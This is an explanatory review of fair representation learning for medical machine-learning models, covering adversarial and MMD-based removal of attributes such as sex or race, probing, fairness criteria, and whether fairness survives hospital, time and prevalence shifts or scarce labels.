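# Fair representation learning in medical machine learning: how it holds up across hospitals, over time and with few labels

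## Fair representations and the changes clinical models meet

Fair representation learning trains a machine learning model so that its internal description of a person carries little or no information about a protected attribute. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age group, across which people judge whether the model is fair. In medicine, the model usually estimates a patient's chance of a disease or of a bad outcome in hospital. Richard Zemel and colleagues proposed fair representation learning in 2013 for automated decisions in general. Medical researchers took it up after finding that models built to detect disease also contain a good deal of information about who the patient is.

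A developer normally checks the fairness of such a model on patients from the same archive that supplied the training data. The hospital then uses it in later years on other patients, scanned by other machines, and often has few confirmed diagnoses to check it against. A model that passed the developer's check can therefore still be unfair when the hospital uses it.

### What the features of a chest X-ray model reveal

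In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) trained deep neural networks to detect 14 conditions, including pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), on chest X-rays from two public archives. CheXpert supplied 127,118 scans from 42,884 patients, and MIMIC-CXR supplied 183,207 scans from 43,209 patients.

Such a network has two parts. The feature extractor, or backbone, passes the scan through many layers, each transforming the output of the one before, and produces a list of numbers called features. The prediction head is a single layer that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability of disease. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts both parts together to minimise the average prediction error, with no term for fairness.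 Nobody assigns a meaning to any single feature, so a person can't tell by reading the list whether it contains information about the patient's sex.

Researchers can test whether a disease model's features encode sex by freezing the feature extractor, discarding the disease head and training a new head to predict sex from the same features. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) did this with ordinary models trained on CheXpert in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, and the new head reached an AUROC of 0.98. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, here a patient of one sex above a patient of the other; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original models were trained to detect disease, without sex as a training target.

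Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, trained classifiers to predict protected attributes directly from several kinds of medical image. On unseen images, the AUROC was about 0.98 for sex from chest X-rays, 0.94 to 0.95 for race (White or not) and over 0.9 for age above or below 60, but only 0.64 for sex from retinal photographs. They use the term "subgroup separability" for how easily the group can be predicted from the input.

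Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported in 2022 the surprising finding that networks can recognise a patient's self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, which expert radiologists do not know how to do. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* later compared a model directly with three board-certified radiologists on 480 chest X-rays. A simple classifier on top of a frozen general-purpose model predicted sex, age and race better than the radiologists did. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yuzhe Yang and colleagues (2024) found demographic information in the features of disease models for eye and skin images as well.

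Researchers worried about shortcuts, which are features that correlate with the label in the source data (the data a model was developed on) but are not signs of the disease. Suppose effusion is more common among men in one archive. A feature that tracks sex then slightly lowers the average prediction error, so ordinary training may put weight on it. At a hospital where men and women have effusion equally often, that weight causes missed cases among women and false alarms among men. Fair representation learning is appealing because the head cannot use sex if the features hold no trace of it.

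### Taking the information out

Zemel and colleagues wanted a representation that removes whatever identifies a person's group, "while retaining as much other information as possible". Their method sorted people into soft clusters, chosen so that knowing a person's cluster gave no information about the protected attribute. It worked on tabular data, but clusters describe a person only coarsely. The version that spread to medical images came from a neighbouring field.

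That field is domain adaptation, where a developer has labelled examples from one source, unlabelled examples from another, and a model that must work on the second. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, trained features from which a classifier could not tell which source an example came from. To get a fair representation one replaces "which source" with "which sex". The network then has three parts: the feature extractor, the disease head and an adversary, which is a second small classifier that predicts the patient's group from the features. In simplified notation the combined loss is

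$$E = L_{\text{disease}}(\theta_f, \theta_y) - \lambda \, L_{\text{group}}(\theta_f, \theta_a)$$

where the θ's are the adjustable weights of the extractor (f), the disease head (y) and the adversary (a), and each L is an average prediction error. Training adjusts the extractor and the disease head to make E small, and the adversary to make E large, which it does by predicting the group well. One round goes like this:

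1. The extractor computes features for a batch of scans.
2. The disease head predicts disease from them and the adversary predicts sex, and the program computes both errors.
3. Each of these two classifiers takes a small step that reduces its own error.
4. The extractor takes a step that reduces the disease error and *increases* the adversary's error.

Step 4 is the unusual one, because standard training software only reduces errors. Ganin and Lempitsky had solved this in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) with a gradient reversal layer, placed between extractor and adversary. On the way forward it passes the features on unchanged. On the way back, when the correction signal (the gradient) travels from the adversary to the extractor, the layer multiplies it by −λ. The extractor's update, with step size μ, becomes

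$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \mu \left( \frac{\partial L_{\text{disease}}}{\partial \theta_f} - \lambda \frac{\partial L_{\text{group}}}{\partial \theta_f} \right)$$

Everything else is standard training.

The weight λ sets the trade-off between the two aims. When λ is zero, the adversary has no effect on the extractor, and the result is an ordinary model. As λ grows, the extractor drops features that help detect disease if they also reveal the patient's group. At the extreme, as Edwards and Storkey (2015) pointed out in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, an extractor can defeat any adversary by outputting the same numbers for every patient, which makes it useless. They also found training hard to balance, because the extractor gets a weak signal from an adversary that is too accurate and an uninformative one from an adversary that is not accurate enough. It sometimes helped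 to stop updating the adversary when its accuracy rose above a threshold, such as 90%, and to stop updating the extractor when that accuracy fell below another, such as 60%.

Edwards and Storkey introduced adversarial training to fairness research, and one of their two fairness datasets was medical. It held about 100,000 American hospital records, with readmission as the outcome and race, coded as Caucasian or not, as the protected attribute.

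Distribution matching does without the adversary. Christos Louizos and colleagues used it in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (2015), where they added a penalty called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to the training loss. *Hierarchical VampPrior Variational Fair Auto-Encoder* (2018) sets out the reasoning: compute the same statistics on the features of both groups, and if they agree, the two sets of features probably come from one distribution. Written with a similarity function k, the penalty is

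$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(z_0, z_0')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z_1, z_1')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(z_0, z_1)]$$

Here z₀ and z₀′ are the features of two random patients from one group, and z₁ and z₁′ are the features of two from the other. The first two terms measure how alike patients are within each group, and the last measures how alike they are across groups. If men and women have the same distribution of features, a random man resembles a random woman as much, on average, as he resembles another man, so the sum is zero. The training loss is the disease error plus a weight times this penalty.

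The MMD penalty depends on the similarity function, though, and a small penalty doesn't prove that the protected attribute has been removed. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) used health insurance data with age over 70 as the protected attribute. Two variants of one of their comparison models differed about thirtyfold in MMD, yet a separately trained network predicted the age group from both with nearly the same accuracy (0.787 and 0.786).

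So far the aim has been marginal invariance, which means the features have the same distribution in every group. This causes trouble when a disease is more common in one group. If 40% of men in an archive have effusion and 20% of women, a feature that detects fluid will be higher on average among men because more of them are ill. The adversary can use that feature to guess sex, so training pushes the extractor to blur the sign it should detect. Class-conditional invariance requires only that the features have the same distribution in every group among patients with the same true label, so training compares sick men with sick women and healthy men with healthy women. In practice, the adversary receives the diagnosis along with the features, or the program computes the MMD penalty separately for sick and healthy patients.

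Madras and colleagues defined adversary objectives for both versions. They averaged the adversary's error within each group, or within each combination of group and label, so that a large group would not dominate a small one. In their setting, a data owner trains the extractor and shares only the features, and other parties with no interest in fairness build classifiers on them. They therefore wanted a guarantee about the features themselves, and they proved one that covers any classifier built on those features.

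Parikh and colleagues describe a weakness of class-conditional invariance. If sick women come to hospital with more advanced disease than sick men but both carry the same label, matching their features gives a severe case in a woman the same representation as a mild case in a man.

### Checking the removal with a probe

An adversary's failure to predict the protected attribute at the end of training is weak evidence that the representation no longer contains it. The adversary may have been too small, or the extractor may have learned to encode the attribute in a form that this particular adversary could not detect. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) warns that a stronger adversary may still recover some of the information that a weaker one missed.

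The proper check for remaining group information is a probe, described above for the chest X-ray model. Researchers freeze the extractor, compute features for patients it has not seen, train a new classifier to predict the group from those features, and measure its AUROC on a third set of patients. Parikh and colleagues ran five probes on each model (a logistic regression, a set of decision trees and three small neural networks) and reported the best result. On one CheXpert task, the AUROC for sex fell from 0.98 under ordinary training to 0.62 after marginal removal and 0.60 after class-conditional removal. This is a large drop, but sex can still be predicted better than chance. Information described as "removed" in this literature has nearly always only been reduced.

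How far to trust a probe depends on its strength and on the baseline it is compared with. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) subtracted from frozen features everything that a linear formula could predict about sex or race, and a small neural network could still predict sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91. Madras and colleagues reported probe accuracy rather than AUROC. Because their groups were unequal in size, always guessing the larger one is right about 74% of the time. The probe's accuracy was 78.7% on ordinary features and 76.1% on their fair features, a small drop that removes about half of its advantage over that baseline.

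A probe measures whether information is present, not whether the prediction head uses it. Glocker and colleagues explain the difference using coloured shapes. The same two measurements can be used to sort the shapes by colour or by form, with different weights for each, and a shape's form may not help at all in finding its colour. Similarly, a disease head and a sex head can share features and weight them differently. Kim and colleagues found that sex was the easiest attribute to read from ordinary chest X-ray models, at 0.942, yet subtracting its linear signal lowered the AUROC for detecting findings by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to read, at 0.774, but subtracting its signal lowered the AUROC by 0.018. Alexander Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, therefore measure a model's fairness separately from how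 strongly it encodes an attribute, and look for a shortcut in the correlation between the two.

### What counts as fair

"Fair" can refer to several criteria, and a model can meet one while failing the others. A fairness gap is the difference between groups in a stated metric. In the invented example below, three models flag patients for follow-up in two groups of 100. In group A, 40 patients are sick, and in group B, 20 are.

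| Model | Group | Sick patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged | Total flagged | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Sick among flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | A | 36 of 40 | 24 of 60 | 60 | 90% | 40% | 60% |
| Calibrated | B | 12 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 20 | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Parity | A | 28 of 40 | 12 of 60 | 40 | 70% | 20% | 70% |
| Parity | B | 16 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 40 | 80% | 30% | 40% |
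| Equal-odds | A | 24 of 40 | 24 of 60 | 48 | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Equal-odds | B | 12 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 44 | 60% | 40% | 27% |

*Demographic parity* means that every group receives positive predictions at the same rate. The parity model meets this criterion by flagging 40 people in each group, although twice as many people are sick in group A.

*Equalized odds* means that every group has the same true-positive rate (the share of sick patients whom the model flags) and the same false-positive rate (the share of healthy patients whom it flags). Only the equal-odds model meets this criterion.

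*Calibration by group* means that in every group, a fraction r of the patients given a risk of r have the disease. Suppose a calibrated model gives flagged patients a risk of 60% and everyone else a risk of 10%. In group A, 36 of the 60 flagged patients and 4 of the 40 unflagged patients are sick. In group B, 12 of the 20 flagged patients and 8 of the 80 unflagged patients are sick. Both risks are correct in both groups, yet the model misses 10% of the sick patients in group A and 40% in group B.

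*Levelling down* means closing a fairness gap by making predictions worse for some or all groups. Replacing the calibrated model with the equal-odds model shrinks the gaps in true-positive rate and false-positive rate from 30 points to zero. If a paper reported only the gaps, this would look like a success, even though group A now has 12 more missed cases and no fewer false alarms, and group B has 24 more false alarms and no more cases found.

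If the prediction head uses only the learned features, each kind of invariance guarantees one of these criteria. When the features have the same distribution in both groups, so do the predictions, which gives demographic parity. When the features match across groups among the sick and among the healthy, the true-positive and false-positive rates also match, which gives equalized odds. Unless prediction is perfect, neither kind gives calibration by group when the disease is more common in one group. In that case, a hospital that wants reliable risk estimates for every group needs a different model from one that wants equal error rates.

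### How clinical data change

A distribution shift is any difference in the patients, the images or records, or the labels between the source data and the target data (the data a model is used on). The two chest X-ray archives that Glocker and colleagues used differ in several of these ways.

The first difference is in the patient mix. Black patients account for 7% of the scans in CheXpert and 19% in MIMIC-CXR. In CheXpert they are on average five to eight years younger than the White and Asian patients, a wider gap than in MIMIC-CXR. Prevalence also differs, with pleural effusion appearing in 41% of CheXpert scans and 25% of MIMIC-CXR scans. Among Black patients, the figures are 33% and 16%. A change in how common a condition is, overall or within one group, is called a prevalence shift. It can also happen inside one hospital. Parikh and colleagues suggest that new diagnostic criteria may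 fit one group better than the old ones did, or that a new contraceptive pill may change the risk for women alone.

The same disease can also look different depending on when patients are scanned. Jones and Glocker give the example of clinics with different rules for referring patients to ultrasound, so that one clinic scans people early in their illness and another scans them late. A model trained at the first clinic would learn from few advanced cases.

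Equipment and record-keeping also create differences in the data that are unrelated to patients' health. In the MIMIC-CXR data that Kim and colleagues used, 60.5% of the images came from portable machines because the archive leans towards intensive care and emergency patients. An outpatient clinic would produce a different mix of images. Kim and colleagues identified each patient's other illnesses from the diagnosis codes that the hospital assigns at discharge, so patients would appear healthier in the records of a hospital that assigns fewer codes.

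Labels also depend on labeling policy. Kim and colleagues used disease labels that software extracted from radiologists' reports, and they left out findings that a report called uncertain or did not mention. Another team might count those findings as absent, which would lower the measured prevalence without any change in the patients. Jones and Glocker describe a version of this problem that affects one group more, in which a language model extracts labels from reports in several languages and does it better in some than in others. Patients whose reports are in the languages it handles less well then get worse labels.

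Any of these changes can also happen over time at a single hospital. The MIMIC-CXR images date from 2011 to 2016, so a model trained on them and used now would be applied to patients treated about a decade later, when medical practice may have changed. Fairness drift is a change in a model's fairness gap after the model is built. A compound shift occurs when the patient mix, the labels and the inputs change together, as they do between almost any two hospitals, and it is then hard to tell which change caused the harm. Machine learning papers have their own names for some of these changes. Creager's lecture slides, *Algorithmic Fairness*, list covariate shift (the inputs change), concept shift (the relation between input and label changes) and subpopulation shift (the mix of groups changes).

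Fair representation learning borrows a method from domain adaptation, but it isn't designed for a change of hospital or scanner. Ganin and colleagues trained features to hide the *domain*, which in medicine would be the hospital or the scanner, and they had unlabelled examples from the target domain during training. Fair representation learning hides the patient's *group* and usually trains on source data only. Parikh and colleagues stress that whether a probe can predict a patient's group from the features depends on the test data as well as the model. Features that hide sex among one hospital's patients may reveal it among another's.

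The purpose of fair representation learning has also changed. According to Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, the method's inventors wanted to enforce demographic parity. Later researchers used it to raise accuracy for every group on data like the training data, or to overcome a distribution shift, with mixed results. A study can report success on one of these aims without testing the others.

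### Two different shortages of labels

Label scarcity means having too few labelled patients, overall or in one group, to train or test a model reliably. The label may be a disease label, which records whether the patient has the condition, or a demographic label, which records the patient's sex, race or age. Hospitals run short of the two kinds for different reasons, and the methods above need them in different places.

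Disease labels take work to produce because someone has to make and record a diagnosis. Even in a large archive, many images lack a definite label. Kim and colleagues started from 230,697 images, and after they excluded uncertain and unmentioned findings, the number with a definite label ranged from 81,015 for the best-covered finding to 12,448 for the least-covered. Marginal removal still works fairly well when labels are missing. As Edwards and Storkey noted, only the disease term of the loss requires the diagnosis, so scans without one can still help train the extractor and the adversary, as long as the patient's sex is recorded.

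Demographic labels are often missing because nobody collected them or because the law or hospital policy restricts their use. A developer with plenty of diagnoses but no record of race can train an ordinary model, but cannot train an adversary to predict race or calculate a fairness gap by race. Coarse records cause a milder version of the same problem. To compare Black with White patients, Kim and colleagues had to exclude all other patients from the race analysis, which left 182,084 images.

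Class-conditional removal needs a disease label and a group label for the same patient, and enough patients in every combination of the two. Parikh and colleagues had too few examples in a non-medical dataset on communities and crime, where one combination had fewer than 80 rows. Class-conditional removal did not shrink the gap in equalized odds there, though it did on their other datasets. The shortage is worse for an uncommon disease. In an archive of 10,000 scans with the racial mix of CheXpert, about 700 come from Black patients. If 5% of those show the disease, the developer has only 35 positive scans from Black patients for training the model, tuning it and testing its fairness.

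## What can be proved about fairness after a shift

A hospital that adopts a model from elsewhere wants to know whether the model will still be fair there, usually before the hospital has many confirmed diagnoses of its own. The proofs below partly answer that question. They assume unlimited patients and, in most cases, one stated kind of shift. Some apply to any classifier, and others only to fair representations.

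X is the input (a scan or a record), Y the diagnosis, G the patient's group, R the list of features that the extractor computes from X, and Ŷ the final yes-or-no prediction. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and a vertical bar means "among patients with the same". Marginal invariance is R ⊥ G, and class-conditional invariance is R ⊥ G | Y.

### Removing group information when nothing shifts

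Developers often split one archive at random into training and test patients, so both sets come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues asked what fair representation learning can achieve in that setting. They divide the input into features that the disease causes, X_D, and features that group membership causes, X_G. In a photograph of a skin lesion, X_D is the lesion and X_G is the colour of the skin around it. They call the data unbiased if X_G adds nothing to the prediction for someone who already knows X_D:

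$$Y \perp X_G \mid X_D$$

Three differences between groups can break this condition. The disease may be more common in one group. It may look different in one group, for example because doctors diagnose that group later. Or the people who label the data may apply different standards to different groups.

Zemel and colleagues had wanted to remove group information and keep everything else. Jones and colleagues turn this wish into two requirements, using mutual information I, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, which is zero when the two are independent. *Effectiveness* means that, on the training data, ordinary features contain information about the group and fair features contain none:

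$$I_{\text{train}}(G; R_{\text{ordinary}}) > I_{\text{train}}(G; R_{\text{fair}}) = 0$$

*Harmlessness* means that, on the test data, the fair features contain as much information about the diagnosis as the whole input does:

$$I_{\text{test}}(Y; R_{\text{fair}}) = I_{\text{test}}(Y; X_D, X_G)$$

The proof that both cannot hold on the same distribution has four steps:

1. Fair features can depend only on X_D, since anything taken from X_G would reveal the group.
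2. Ordinary training, by assumption, uses X_G only if X_G helps to predict the label. Ordinary features therefore contain group information only when the training data are biased, so effectiveness requires biased training data.
3. Fair features ignore X_G. If X_G helps to predict the label among the test patients, the fair features have lost something useful, so harmlessness requires unbiased test data.
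4. If training and test patients come from the same distribution, the data cannot be biased in one set and unbiased in the other.

Fair representation learning has nothing to remove when the data are unbiased, and it lowers accuracy when they are biased. The proof does not show by how much. Jones and colleagues call the method futile for anyone who cares about accuracy on patients like those in the training set, and their experiments on medical images support this.

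"Accuracy" here means agreement with the recorded label. If doctors under-diagnose women, knowing a patient's sex helps a model repeat the doctors' omissions, and a fair model that scores worse on the archive may serve women better. Testing on a random split of the archive cannot reveal this, because the test labels contain the same omissions.

Step 2 assumes that ordinary training ignores irrelevant information. Jones and colleagues accept that this assumption may fail when a model has too little training data or has not finished learning. Removing group information might then help even without a shift, by steering training away from accidental patterns. They doubt that this matters much for large networks trained on large datasets, but many medical datasets are small. The assumption is doubtful even for large datasets. Kim and colleagues could predict sex very accurately from ordinary chest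 X-ray features, yet subtracting the linear signal for sex barely changed disease detection, which suggests that the network had kept information it did not need. Parikh and colleagues likewise conclude that all their ordinary models encoded the group more strongly than accurate prediction required.

Step 1 is stricter than it should be. Suppose a marker on a scan reads five units higher in men than in women at the same stage of disease, and the disease is equally common in both. An extractor can infer the patient's sex from X_G, subtract five units for men and output the corrected marker. That output is independent of sex even though the extractor used X_G to compute it, and it keeps all the marker's information about the disease. An ordinary network might store the raw marker and the patient's sex as separate features, in which case removing the information about sex is both effective and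 harmless when there is no shift.

A weaker form of the practical conclusion still holds despite both objections. An extractor computes the fair features R from X, so R cannot contain more information about the diagnosis than X does. A model that uses R can therefore be more accurate than an ordinary model that makes full use of X only when there is a shift or a shortage of data.

### The least that demographic parity costs

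When the bias is a difference in prevalence, there is a minimum price. Write π₀ and π₁ for the prevalence in two groups and e₀ and e₁ for the fraction of patients in each group whom the model gets wrong. Any classifier with demographic parity then satisfies

$$e_0 + e_1 \ge |\pi_0 - \pi_1|$$

Parikh and colleagues state this bound and credit it to earlier work by Daniel McNamara, Han Zhao and others. It has a short proof. A group's positive rate equals its prevalence plus the share of patients who are false alarms, minus the share who are missed cases. The positive rate therefore differs from prevalence by at most the sum of these two shares, which is the group's total error. Under demographic parity both groups have the same positive rate, q. The distances from q to π₀ and from q to π₁ add up to at least the distance between π₀ and π₁, so the two groups' total errors do too.

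Suppose a detector is perfect in an archive where 40% of men and 20% of women are sick, but it has to flag 30% of each group. It must then miss 10 sick men in every 100 men and raise 10 false alarms in every 100 women, so the two groups' error rates add up to 0.20. If it has to flag 40% of each group, all the errors are false alarms among women (20 in every 100). If it has to flag 20%, they are all missed cases among men (20 in every 100). The sum is 0.20 in all three cases, so the bound does not determine which group has the errors, or whether they are missed disease or false alarms that lead to unnecessary follow-up.

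The bound is weak for rare diseases. If prevalence is 1% in one group and 3% in the other, it only requires the two groups' error rates to sum to at least 0.02. A useless model that flags nobody satisfies parity, and its error rates sum to 0.04.

### A prevalence shift between two hospitals

The futility argument and the parity bound each concern a single population. The simplest way to introduce a second hospital is to change only how common the disease is within each group. Sick women at the second hospital look like sick women at the first, and the same holds for healthy women and for men. Formally, the distribution of X given Y and G stays fixed while the prevalence in each group changes.

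Marginal invariance guarantees demographic parity and class-conditional invariance guarantees equalized odds, but only on data where the invariance holds. Parikh and colleagues prove that only the class-conditional kind survives a pure prevalence shift. The extractor is fixed, so if sick women produce the same inputs as before, they also produce the same features, and groups whose features matched within each diagnosis still match. Marginal invariance concerns a mixture instead:

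$$P(R \mid G = g) = \pi_g \, P(R \mid Y = 1, g) + (1 - \pi_g) \, P(R \mid Y = 0, g)$$

When the prevalence π_g changes, the mixture changes with it, and two mixtures that coincided at one hospital generally come apart at another.

In an invented example, each hospital has 1,000 patients per group. The model has a true-positive rate of 0.70 and a false-positive rate of 0.20 in group 0, and a true-positive rate of 0.60 and a false-positive rate of 0.10 in group 1.

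| Hospital | Group | Prevalence | Sick patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged | Positive rate | Sick among flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10% | 70 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 25% | 28% |
| A | 1 | 30% | 180 of 300 | 70 of 700 | 25% | 72% |
| B | 0 | 20% | 140 of 200 | 160 of 800 | 30% | 47% |
| B | 1 | 20% | 120 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 20% | 60% |

The model has perfect demographic parity at hospital A, where the difference in disease prevalence between the two groups exactly offsets the difference in their error rates. At hospital B the same model has a parity gap of 10 percentage points, because the groups have equal prevalence and nothing offsets the difference in error rates. The gaps in true-positive rate and false-positive rate are 0.10 at both hospitals. The shift preserves these gaps, just as it would have preserved equal error rates.

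This does not require fair representations. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove it for any fixed rule that compares a score with a threshold. Writing TPR and FPR for the true-positive and false-positive rates, the positive rate in a group is

$$q_g = \pi_g \, \text{TPR}_g + (1 - \pi_g) \, \text{FPR}_g$$

so a change in prevalence moves q_g by that change times (TPR_g − FPR_g). Parity survives only if this product is the same in both groups, which is always true of a useless model whose TPR equals its FPR. In the example, TPR − FPR is 0.50 in both groups, so parity would have survived if both prevalences had risen by the same number of percentage points. It would not have survived if both had doubled: the positive rates would then be 30% and 40%.

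The same formula shows why a model cannot normally meet both criteria at once. If the groups share a TPR and an FPR, their positive rates differ by (π₀ − π₁)(TPR − FPR). This is zero only when the prevalences are equal or when TPR equals FPR, which makes the model no better than chance.

Equalized odds does not imply equal accuracy either. A group's total error is its miss rate weighted by prevalence plus its false-alarm rate weighted by one minus prevalence. In the example, it rises from 21% to 22% in group 0 and falls from 19% to 16% in group 1. In *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) tried to achieve equal accuracy as well by combining class-conditional alignment with a balanced error rate, which gives the error rates on sick and healthy patients equal weight, however many there are of each.

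Hospitals that lack diagnoses can exploit the result. Solving the formula for prevalence gives

$$\pi_g = \frac{q_g - \text{FPR}_g}{\text{TPR}_g - \text{FPR}_g}$$

Hospital B can estimate each group's prevalence from the share of its patients the model flags and the error rates from hospital A. For group 0 this gives (0.30 − 0.20) / 0.50 = 20%, which is correct. Asiaee and Aryan's correction uses this idea to estimate prevalence from unlabelled patients, then adjusts the risk scores and sets a separate threshold for each group so that parity holds again. They tested it on synthetic and semi-synthetic data.

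The correction assumes that nothing except prevalence changed. Suppose the true prevalence in group 0 at hospital B were still 10% and a new scanner had raised the false-positive rate to about 26%. The model would again flag 30% of the group, and the formula would again give a prevalence of 20%, which would now be wrong. The loss of equalized odds would also go unnoticed.

### When fairness carries over to a new site

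A prevalence shift is one case of a more general question: which parts of the data must stay the same for a given criterion to carry over? Singh, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift*, gave sufficient conditions, and Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, summarised them. Let S be the site, source or target, and V the inputs that the classifier uses. For any classifier, ordinary or fair:

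- The chance of an error on a given input carries over if Y ⊥ S | V. Patients with the same inputs must have the same chance of disease at both sites.
- The demographic parity gap carries over if V ⊥ S | G. Each group must look the same at both sites.
- The equalized odds gap carries over if V ⊥ S | Y, G. Sick members of each group must look the same at both sites, and so must healthy members.

The last two follow because the prediction is a function of V and the two criteria compare how predictions are distributed within exactly those sets of patients. The condition on error fixes the error for each kind of input but lets the average change, so a hospital that sees more of the difficult cases will have a higher average error.

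These conditions can be matched to the common kinds of shift, named below as in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022). "No" means that the criterion is not guaranteed, though it may still hold.

| What changes at the new site | Error on a given input | Demographic parity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the share of patients from each group (demographic shift) | Yes, if the inputs identify the group | Yes | Yes |
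| Only the prevalence within groups (label shift) | No | No | Yes |
| Only the mix of inputs within groups (covariate shift) | Yes, if the inputs identify the group | No | No |
| Only the rule for assigning labels (a concept shift) | No | Yes | No |
| Only the appearance of the disease, for example on a new scanner (another concept shift) | No | No | No |

A model that satisfies demographic parity still satisfies it after the labelling rule changes, because the criterion does not depend on labels. But the model may now be wrong far more often in one group.

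Barrainkua and colleagues note that most real shifts are compound, and a compound shift can break every condition at once. Schrouff and colleagues give the example of a new imaging device, which produces different images. If the device reaches some groups more than others, and the healthier or sicker members of those groups, it also changes the patient mix and the prevalence.

A hospital also has trouble checking the conditions in advance. The condition for demographic parity involves only inputs and groups, so a hospital can test it with unlabelled patient data. Singh and colleagues point out that a hospital cannot test the others without diagnoses from the target site. They rely instead on a causal graph, a diagram in which experts mark how each variable influences the others and which variables may differ between sites. An algorithm then searches for a set of inputs that satisfies the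 conditions and trains a classifier on that set with a fairness constraint.

Their simplest example is a flu model that uses exposure risk, age group and body temperature. Some sites measure temperature in the clinic and others let patients report it, so the algorithm drops temperature. In simulations, dropping it kept accuracy stable across sites but made the model less fair until they added the fairness constraint.

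They also predicted acute kidney injury in about 24,000 intensive care patients. They created a shift by removing half of the women from the training data and deleting one blood test from half of the target records. Their method reduced the violation of equalized odds on the target patients by 47% and lowered the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of accuracy suited to uncommon outcomes, by 0.8%. All the records came from one archive, and because the researchers designed the shift, they knew which test to leave out of the model's inputs. They selected inputs and constrained predictions rather than training a fair representation.

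For a fair representation, the condition for equalized odds needs to hold only for the features, R ⊥ S | Y, G, which is easier than requiring it of the whole input. Class-conditional training supplies a second condition, R ⊥ G | Y among the source patients. Together, the two conditions guarantee equalized odds at the target. For example, the features of sick women at the target are distributed like those of sick women at the source, which are distributed like those of sick men at the source and therefore like those of sick men at the target. Training that only hides the group does nothing to ensure the first condition.

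### Limited shifts and arbitrary ones

When a condition fails only slightly, a bound on the damage is more useful than a yes or no. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, derive such bounds for any fixed classifier, starting from whatever fairness gap it had at the source. Suppose the prevalence in group g changes by at most B_g and nothing else changes within the groups. For two groups, the parity gap then satisfies

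$$\text{gap}_{\text{target}} \le \text{gap}_{\text{source}} + \sum_g B_g \, |\text{TPR}_g - \text{FPR}_g|$$

The bound follows from the formula for the positive rate, because each group's rate can change by at most its own term in the sum. For the two hospitals it is 0 + 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.10, which equals the actual gap because the two prevalences moved in opposite directions. Had both risen by 10 points, the bound would still be 0.10 but the gap would be zero. A more accurate model has a larger TPR − FPR, which makes the bound larger, so its parity can change more when prevalence changes.

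Under covariate shift the size of the change is harder to express. Chen and colleagues use the weight ω, which is how much more common a kind of input is in a group at the target than at the source, and they bound the parity gap by

$$\text{gap}_{\text{target}} \le \text{gap}_{\text{source}} + \sum_g \sqrt{q_g (1 - q_g) \, \text{Var}(\omega_g)}$$

where q_g is the positive rate at the source. The change in a group's positive rate equals the covariance between the prediction and the weight, and a covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations. The square root is that product. Take a model that flags 25% of each group, and a new hospital where each kind of patient is typically 20% more or less common than before. Each group then contributes 0.43 × 0.20, or about 0.087, and the bound allows a gap of 17 percentage points. A shift of ordinary size is enough to make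 the guarantee nearly worthless.

Under covariate shift, the worst case for true-positive rates is found by calculating the lowest and highest rate each group could have after a shift of the stated size, then taking the least fair combination.

They compared the bounds with real changes in about 1.6 million American census records, using ordinary linear classifiers that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. For classifiers trained on 2014 data and applied to the same state in 2018, the label-shift bound was higher than the true change in the parity gap but of the same order of magnitude. When classifiers were moved between states, the covariate-shift bound on parity was useful only for some decision thresholds. The bounds do not cover compound shifts, because adding the two bounds would require knowing the population halfway through the shift.

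If nothing limits the shift, no useful representation can guarantee demographic parity for every population. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves this. For any model that flags some people and not others, there is a kind of patient in one group whom it flags and a kind in the other group whom it does not. In a clinic that sees only these two kinds, the model flags everyone in one group and nobody in the other, so the parity gap is 100 percentage points. The guarantee fails for any representation that is not constant, because it allows some model of this sort.

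Equalized odds can fail in a similar way, even if the rule that links inputs to diagnoses stays the same. Unless the model is always right or always wrong, there is a population on which its error rates differ sharply between groups. In the simplest case, all the sick women at the clinic are of a kind the model misses, while all the sick men are of a kind it catches. This does not contradict the result for prevalence shifts, because here the sick women no longer look like those at the source.

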